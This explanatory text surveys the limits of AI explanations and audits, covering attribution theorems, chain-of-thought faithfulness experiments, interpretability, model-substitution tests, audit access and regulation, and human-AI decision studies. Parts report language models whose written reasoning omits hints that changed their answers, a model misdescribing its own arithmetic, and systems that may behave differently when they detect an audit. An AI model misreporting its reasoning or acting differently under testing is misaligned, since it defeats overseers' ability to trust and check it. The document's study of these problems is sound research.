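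### What Shapley values cannot reveal

Karim's three possible models illustrate a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods whose contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference value, and which treat each input separately if the model does. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which is popular for neural networks. They proved that any contribution such a method reports is compatible with any response of the model to a small change in that input, provided the model can be as flexible as an ordinary neural network. A positive contribution from income therefore does not show that a higher income would raise the output, and a contribution of zero does not show that income has no effect. Without further knowledge of the model, someone who uses the contribution alone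 to predict whether a small increase in income would raise the output has no guarantee of doing better than a coin toss.

The theorem shows what can happen but not how often, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then used several explanation methods to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that examine only small changes to the input did much better on some of the table datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

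Shapley values can be calculated correctly and still not tell Karim what would happen if his circumstances changed, because they divide up the difference between his risk and a reference risk. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. This takes one query for each change Karim wants to test, but it can take many more when someone does not know which change to look for. The researchers calculate that checking whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark could take about 20,000 queries for a 90% chance of detecting an effect.

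### Disagreement between methods, and between models

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction because they measure different things. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, and 21 had encountered these disagreements. One had seen a loan refusal where a bankruptcy was a reason for the refusal according to one method and a reason against it according to another.

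The researchers also trained a neural network to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high or low risk, and explained its outputs with six methods. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. When the team showed such conflicts to people who work with explanations, in 86% of responses they described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted that they did not know what to do. A lender could therefore pick whichever method gave the most convenient reason. People can also manipulate explanations to make a biased model appear fair.

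Agreement between two explanation methods does not show that either is right, because they can share a weakness. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have the properties that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem requires, so agreement between them may falsely reassure a user.

Explanations can also change when a developer retrains a model on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses two closely related inputs, income and the ratio of debt to income. Chance during training determines which one the model uses more, so each can rank as more important about half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also give a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are this closely related, no ranking can at once reflect each model correctly, stay the same after retraining and put every input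 in order.

Averaging the explanations of 25 or more models makes the ranking stable, but Karim wants to know about the one model used to refuse him. An explanation of that model can be correct even if another model's would differ. The instability matters more when a lender claims to have learned why people default. In the loan-default data that Rudin and colleagues studied, scrambling an outside risk estimate raised one model's error by 18% but raised the error of another, about equally accurate model by only 2%. An explanation of either model would be a poor guide to what makes borrowers risky. More data can reduce this instability. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) found that SHAP explanations of equally good models varied widely when the models had learned from fewer than 128 records, and grew more alike as the number of records increased.

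### Validation instead of explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanations are unlikely to help doctors decide about individual patients. They want hospitals to test models thoroughly instead, both on their own patients and elsewhere, and warn against requiring explanations before a model can be used.

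Heat maps are meant to colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output, but they do not show what the network responded to there. If a map highlights part of a lung, a doctor still does not know whether the network responded to a shadow, the edge of the heart or the texture of the image. Rudin gives the example of a photo whose map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "transverse flute". Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a test of seven heat-map methods on X-rays showing ten common conditions, in which the maps were worse than radiologists at locating the disease. The maps may still have shown correctly which parts of the image the network used, since a network can rely on the wrong part. But a doctor cannot tell whether the map or the network is at fault, and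 either way the map does not show where the disease is.

Explanations also need testing, but they are seldom tested. A systematic review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, found that few studies had tested their systems on data from elsewhere or measured whether the explanations helped clinicians. According to the review, a model may stay accurate in a new clinic while relying on different features there, so explanations that made sense at the first clinic may not make sense at the second.

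Validation is better than explanations for deciding whether a hospital should use a model. It is less useful for finding out what went wrong, as the Mount Sinai pneumonia network showed, and it cannot show whether the model was right about a particular patient.

### Does a language model's reasoning mention what swayed it?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this looks like the model's own explanation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how often this reasoning mentions something that changed the answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*.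 Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length and detail are not evidence that the reasoning is honest.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, using hints that all pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer 10,276 times. Overall, their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, but the figure ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The type of hint made a large difference:

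| Hint | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 54% |
| The question's data contain an answer key | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79% |

The hints that were least often acknowledged in models' explanations are also the ones that most resemble everyday office work. A benefits officer who writes "I think this claim is fraudulent" may get a detailed analysis that supports that view, with no sign that the remark influenced it.

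These percentages depend heavily on the method. In Young's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 75% of cases, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment, and possibly an update to the model. Grading the same answers a second way raised the overall figure from 70% to 83%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 68% to 99%. The experiments show that such omissions are common, but a customer cannot apply the measured rates to another model or task.

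A customer learns even less if the provider withholds the reasoning trace and shows only the final answer. In a rough count of keywords, Young found words related to the hint in about 88% of the reasoning traces but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that researchers have read too much into such experiments. Written reasoning has to compress a vast calculation into a few sentences, so it may omit a hint and still correctly describe the steps it mentions. In their tests on small open models, replacing the reasoning with three dots often changed the answer, even where the reasoning had not mentioned the hint, so in those cases the reasoning had affected the answer. Over 16 attempts at a question, one model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning the professor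 at least once, but two others stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of mentioning hints hidden in the question's data or formatting.

This is a fair correction to the claim that written reasoning is worthless, but it is less reassuring for someone who needs a fact the reasoning omits. If the model wrote only about Nadia's debts, she could not contest the role of her district, even if every sentence were true. The lender will also normally read one answer, not 16.

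### Research on the internals of language models

Researchers who can examine a model's internals do not have to rely on what it writes. They look for features, patterns of activity that correspond to an idea such as "Texas", and circuits, the connections through which some features influence others. They can then suppress a feature and see whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava used related methods on open models and found that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions the hint.

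In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published detailed traces of circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. This explanation was plausible but wrong, and the researchers could tell only by examining the model's internals. But they got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A short prompt could take hours of work, and even the successful traces captured only part of the calculation.

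As of late 2026, researchers can identify many features, trace some circuits and build more readable mid-sized models such as Steerling-8B. They still cannot fully explain why a leading model gave a particular answer.

An API customer cannot use even these partial methods on a closed model, because the methods require the model's weights or the numbers that pass between its layers, and the customer receives neither. The provider could run the analysis and report the result, but the customer could not check it. Studying a similar open model would not establish how the closed one reaches its answers, since two models can give the same answers for different reasons. A lender that wants to examine a model's internals therefore has to run an open-weight model itself and hire people who know how to analyze it.

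## What testing through an API can and cannot show

A lender that uses a closed model can send it past applications and compare its answers with what the lender already knows about those cases, although it cannot trace the model's internal circuits. Researchers and regulators can often run the same kind of test. These tests can measure how often the model goes wrong on a known kind of case, but they cannot show that it has no serious faults. A customer may also be unable to tell whether the provider served the model it named.

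*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because the outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice. Documents do not provide this evidence. Auditors can also use queries to test cases that have not come up yet, without needing to know how the model is designed.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose the lender draws 300 applications at random from its files and the model gets every one right. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is

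(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If the lender sees none, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In general, *n* tests without a failure show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

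Ruling out rare errors in this way takes many tests. A hospital that wants to show that a model suggests a dangerous dose less than once in 10,000 notes needs about 30,000 tests with no such error, and a pharmacist has to check each one. The tests must also be independent, so thirty rewordings of each of ten applications are closer to ten tests than to 300.

The limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. If 2% of the lender's applicants are self-employed, a sample of 300 includes about six of them, and six tests without an error support only the claim that the failure rate for that group is below 39%. A model that was wrong about a third of self-employed applicants and right about everyone else would pass all 300 tests about 13% of the time. Its overall failure rate would be 0.7%, so the claim of "under 1%" would be true. The lender could test 300 self-employed applicants separately,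 but it would first have to suspect a problem with that group.

The limit also applies only to the version tested. It may not hold if the provider updates the model without notice or serves a different model part of the time.

### When a provider bills for one model and serves another

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this model substitution in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* A host may answer some requests with a smaller, older or compressed model to save money, or redirect them when the right model is overloaded. If it does this for a random 10% of requests, about 30 of the lender's 300 test answers come from the substitute. The test then measures a mixture of the two models, and the host can change that mixture at any time.

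The tests that Chauvin and colleagues used to find silent updates compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones, so they cannot show whether it served the right model at the start. Cai and colleagues examined several methods that try to show this. Asking the model its name fails because a compressed model gives the same name as the original, and a hidden instruction can make a model give a false one. Earlier work found that a program trained to recognise each model's writing style was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, but it did no better than guessing on original and compressed versions of the same model. A third method compares a batch of replies with reference replies from the genuine model, but it is much less likely to detect a substitute that produces only a fraction of the replies. A dishonest host can also recognise well-known test questions and send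 only those to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for partial substitution that uses ordinary user prompts and needs only the returned text. Detecting substitution is difficult because honest hosts also choose different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and system prompts, usually without documenting them. A tester who treated every difference as fraud would wrongly accuse many of these hosts.

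The test first scores each reply by how surprising it is under the claimed model. A token's surprisal is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the claimed model gives that token. The score of a reply is

*z* = (total surprisal − expected total) ÷ standard deviation of the total.

If a reply has 25 tokens and the claimed model chooses each one from two options, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, it will pick the unlikely option five times on average, with a standard deviation of two. A reply with five unlikely tokens scores 0, and a reply with 12 scores 3.5, because 12 is 3.5 standard deviations above the average.

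The next step adjusts for the host's settings. If an honest host uses a higher temperature, every reply may contain more unlikely tokens, perhaps seven on average, and some honest replies will look suspicious. The program tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. In the example this is about 1.47, the temperature at which the claimed model would use seven unlikely tokens on average. The reply with 12 unlikely tokens then scores only 2.2. A substitute model that writes one reply in ten barely shifts the best-fitting temperature, so its unusual replies still stand out.

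Finally, the program counts the replies that score above 3 and compares the count with a limit. To set the limit, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model on their own machines under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings. For each combination, they found the count that an honest host would exceed in at most 5% of audits, and they used the highest of these counts. The limits ranged from 5 to 8 out of 200 replies. If a host uses a substitute model for 10% of replies, the substitute writes about 20 of the 200, so a fairly large share of those must score above 3 for the program to detect it.

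### How often the test works

The researchers knew of no host that was cheating, so they mixed replies from real substitutes with replies from the claimed model. The table shows how often the test detected the main substitute for each of two models. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Claimed model | Main substitute | Replies | 5% substituted, 200 requests | 10%, 200 requests | 25%, 200 requests | 10%, 400 requests |
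|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | short | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | long | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B | short | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B | long | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Models from other families were easier to detect. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on the 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took at most about eight minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers also adapted two earlier tests and calibrated them on the same honest settings. With 200 requests and short replies, neither test detected the main substitute at 10%.

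The new test usually missed Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, when its replies came from the developer's own platform instead of another host. On long replies, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the replies and the auditor sent 400 requests. On short replies, it detected the substitution 42% of the time when the auditor sent 200 requests and the substitute wrote 10% of the replies. An endpoint that passes the test may therefore still be substituting another model.

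A failed test does not prove fraud either. One host openly adds its own system prompt to requests for Qwen3.8-27B, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. The customer should ask a host that fails the test for an explanation before accusing it.

The method's most important limit for high-stakes decisions is that the auditor needs the claimed model's weights to compute each token's surprisal under that model. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, but a bank that buys a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic does not have its weights, so it cannot run the test. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, protected parts of a chip that can supply evidence of which model ran. Providers would have to adopt this hardware, because customers cannot add it from outside.

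A system can also behave differently during an audit than in ordinary use, either because its owner arranged this or because the model responds to signs of a test. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant faults that no practical number of queries would reveal.

### What auditors gain from deeper access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, conclude that auditors need more than queries when the stakes call for close scrutiny. They point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The 3/*n* rule, for example, assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. Each kind of access lets auditors do something more:

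| Access | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Black-box | running test cases and searching for failures by trial and error |
| Grey-box (some internal information, such as token probabilities) | using that information to guide the search |
| White-box | calculating which inputs would cause failures, studying the internals and retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | checking the training data, code, design decisions and the developer's own test results |

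White-box access makes the search for failures much faster. To find out which pixels of an X-ray could change a diagnosis, an auditor with only queries might have to alter them one at a time, and an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million. With the weights, a single calculation backwards through the network estimates the effect of a small change to every pixel at once. Auditors without the weights sometimes develop an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way, but an auditor cannot count on a closed model sharing an open model's weaknesses.

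Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which queries do poorly. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. Queries can reveal cases of this, but finding none may only mean that the auditor asked the wrong questions. If nothing inside the model distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that it treats them alike. In practice, auditors cannot yet be sure they have looked in the right places, because the methods for reading a model's internals are too incomplete.

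For a credit score or a medical alert, outside-the-box access may be the most useful kind, and it requires the least technical skill. The list of inputs was enough to cast doubt on Epic's first sepsis model. Training records can show that a developer used data from an unrepresentative group, and auditors can see from its internal test results which areas the developer has already covered, so they can concentrate on the rest. Auditors who know about a filter can also test the model with and without it. Through an ordinary API they see only the combined result, so they can't distinguish a weak model behind a good filter from a safe model until somebody gets past the filter.

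In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for average performance, since a lender can learn how often a model misclassifies typical applicants by testing it on a good sample, but not by reading its code. Casper and colleagues want deeper access in addition to queries so that auditors can find rare failures and their causes.

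### How companies could protect their secrets

Companies worry that auditors with deeper access would leak weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard against such leaks, which a company can combine.

The technical safeguard is an interface through which auditors run their analyses on the company's computers without copying the weights. In one version, auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests on these, and then submit the tests for the company to run on the real ones. The interface needs careful design because a skilled person could use some internal numbers to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that companies should be able to object to particular requests, with a third party settling the dispute. Such interfaces are still at an early stage. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier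 AI Auditing*, report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system in which neither side sees the other's secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

Auditors can also work at the company's own site, as inspectors of nuclear facilities do. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The legal safeguards are modelled on financial auditing, where contracts and professional rules punish auditors who reveal what they have seen and bar them from conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk of leaks, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

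### What a serious audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of frontier AI developers, the companies whose general-purpose models are no more than about a year behind the best. They describe four levels of assurance and give very rough estimates of the cost:

| Level | Length | Access | Cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with filters on or off, and some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | gaps between documents and actual practice |
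| 2 | months | parts of the internals, company records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | several years | all internals, training data and continuous monitoring | several million dollars a year | extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | continuous | the same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | several million dollars a year | entirely new ways of cheating |

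They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Even the first level requires more access than customers have, because customers cannot switch off a provider's filters or compare unreleased versions. At the second level, auditors would also check that the model they examined is the one the company serves, which would fill the gap that API-TAIL leaves for closed models.

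In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each report to state the conditions under which it remains valid and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain business from such a regime, but that does not weaken the argument that companies should not check their own work.

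### What the law requires

Illinois is the only US state that requires outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and lets the developer require on-site review, restrict note-taking and demand confidentiality. Casper and colleagues proposed much the same safeguards. The developer pays the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result.

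The audit examines only whether the developer has complied with the part of the Act that requires a published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in ways such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. An auditor might find that a company has fully followed its plan without learning how accurate its model is on loan applications. The developer may also redact the report before publishing it or sending it to the state, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full text.

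California's law, in force since January 2026, does not require audits. New York's original law did, but the state removed that requirement in March 2026, before the law took effect (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended version starts on 1 January 2027. Both states require large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, so a company that used none can comply by reporting that. Two members of Congress have released a draft bill that would have the federal government license organisations to audit large developers.

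The EU has a code of practice for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code is voluntary, and its drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

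### Developers are covered, but banks and hospitals are not

All these rules apply to companies that develop very large models. In the three states, the rules cover a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, far more than a credit-scoring or sepsis-alert model needs. A bank that buys access to a large model does not become its developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that New York's law excludes companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models, including through an API. Cooley advises companies that retrain or substantially modify such a model to check whether the law applies to them.

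Any duty a bank or hospital has to test a model therefore comes from other laws, such as those on lending, medical devices or discrimination. New York City's hiring rule is closer to what an affected person would want, because it requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. But a tool can treat two groups equally and still be bad at choosing employees.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, with particularly strict requirements in areas such as health and defence. A public hospital could then refuse to buy a model whose developer had not allowed an audit. The hospital would still have to test the model on its own patients, because the audit would cover the developer's safety practices and not, for example, how often the model misreads a dose in that hospital's notes.

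## Do people decide better with readable models than with opaque ones?

Even when a hospital has tested a model well, a doctor usually reads the output and makes the decision. People on several sides of this debate assume that doctors, judges and loan officers will use a model better if they can see how it works. Rudin, for example, expects people to find a readable model's mistakes more easily. In experiments, people who see a simple model's formula understand it better, but their decisions are not reliably better. They sometimes miss errors that people with an opaque model correct.

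### Apartment prices with and without the formula

To isolate the effect of readability, researchers have to keep a model's predictions the same and change only how much of the model people see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that did this, with 3,800 online participants who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. Others saw only the predicted price. Two more groups had a model with eight inputs instead of two, again with or without the formula.

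People who saw the short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did. On ordinary apartments, the model's average error was smaller than its users', so overriding it made their estimates worse.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, far more than they are likely to be worth in such a small home. People should have overridden the model, but in the first two experiments those who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not.

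Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so many numbers that they overlooked the strange layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, and the formula no longer made a difference. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people less likely to correct the error if they saw no warning, but there was no clear difference among those who did.

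These results are a good reason not to show every user the whole formula, but they do not mean that readability is useless. The researchers knew which apartment the model would misprice because they could read in the formula how much it added for each bathroom. Doctors found the asthma problem in the pneumonia model in the same way. A readable model can therefore help people who check it for faults in advance, even if it distracts people working through one case after another. The participants were also laypeople who earned the same fee whatever they answered, and they knew much less about their subject than the power engineers who improved Rudin's manhole model.

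### Explanations and wrong advice

Post-hoc explanations have a similar problem, because they tend to make people agree with a model whether or not it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). In many earlier studies, explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI was so much more accurate than the people that copying its answers would have worked even better. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

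On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, so their overrides helped. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI did not improve accuracy, which was 88%. The results were similar on the other two tasks. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong.

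Explanations written by language models can have the same effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. All saw predictions by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and most also saw its explanations, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often, but no style made their decisions more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, the explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as agreement with correct ones.

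In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the best recent result in favour of explanations. They gave 80 people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that the model was right about 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answers were right 48.5% of the time, so they would have done better by copying every answer. People who also saw its explanations were right 72.5% of the time. They accepted more of the correct answers (89% compared with 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% compared with 27.5%).

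Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles. In one puzzle experiment, 27 people answered, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer. The explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 49%, but made them more confident.

The difference between the tasks may be that people can check an argument about a logic question against the text, whereas a loan officer cannot check a prediction that an applicant will default in the same way. The LSAT explanations could also help without making the model more readable, because an argument for answer B can help someone solve the problem even if it does not describe how the model arrived at B.

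### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people accept wrong advice because they have stopped thinking about the problem, it might help to make them think first. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. The researchers wrote the AI's suggestions themselves and made a quarter of them wrong. Some of the 199 people in the analysis saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing either.

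| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation delayed or on request | 57% | 27% |

Making people think first reduced their over-reliance on the AI. When its suggestion about a meal was wrong, 48% of them followed it, compared with 64% of people who were shown the suggestion immediately. People with no AI still did far better on those meals.

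Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and people who had to think first corrected 19 percentage points more of its errors, which alone should have raised accuracy by almost five points. They may therefore also have rejected slightly more of its good advice, though the experiment was too small to be sure. A hospital might still prefer to make people think first if accepting a wrong suggestion could kill a patient and rejecting a correct one would only lead to another test.

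### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

These experiments differ so much that any one of them could be misleading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation.

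If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended on the kind of task and on who was better at it:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
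|---|---|
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

One of the studies they discuss shows the last two patterns using the same experimental design. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. When classifying photos of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. This is discouraging for tasks such as predicting loan default, where a model may well be more accurate than the loan officer supervising it.

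Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The analysis did not compare readable models with opaque ones, but it gives no reason to expect a typical explanation to help a loan officer spot the model's errors.

A newer analysis covers only generative AI, such as language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers and extract their results. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), although the second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This fits the LSAT result, but the studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also excluded simple predictive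 models, so the analysis provides little evidence about credit or bail scores.

Comparing a person who uses a model with whichever of the two does better alone is a demanding test, and not always the relevant one. If the law requires a judge to decide, a court cannot choose the model alone, so it needs to know whether judges do better with the model than without it.

### Too much reliance and too little

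People can make less accurate decisions by following bad advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting good advice (under-reliance). *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) summarises research that has found both. People often discount an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it make mistakes, but tend to prefer it to human advice when they know nothing about how well either performs.

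In the LSAT experiment, people who saw only the model's answers rejected more than a third of the correct ones and failed to fix most of the wrong ones. Telling them to trust the model more would have reduced the first error and probably increased the second.

Specialists can also fail to benefit from an AI's advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's probabilities for each condition. Accuracy meant agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not make them more accurate on average.

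The radiologists' own estimates moved towards the AI's probabilities, which helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They would have done better to override it less when it was confident and more when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues found two errors that together explain this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its opinion as independent of their own although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is 70% likely because of a faint shadow, and the AI also gives 70%. If the disease had a 50% chance before anyone looked at the image, two independent opinions would justify a probability of about 84%. But if the AI's figure comes from the same shadow, the probability should stay at 70%. Counting the same evidence twice can make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without the AI, whereas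 giving the AI too little weight would only lose some of its benefit.

The radiologists became more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. But they made mistakes when combining it with the AI's advice, so the researchers calculate that it would be best to leave most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. This may help explain why the MASAI procedure worked better, because the AI also determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

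### Judges who override risk scores

Judges may override a score because they disagree about the risk or have goals other than minimizing it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the effects of Virginia's introduction of risk scores for sentencing. The scores changed individual sentences but led to no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

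According to the abstract of the 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, but judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges also systematically gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores suggested, which partly explains why reoffending did not fall. The judges were not necessarily wrong to do this, because many people think that a 19-year-old deserves more leniency than a 40-year-old even if he is more likely to reoffend. The score measured only risk, so the judges had to decide for themselves how much leniency to give for youth.

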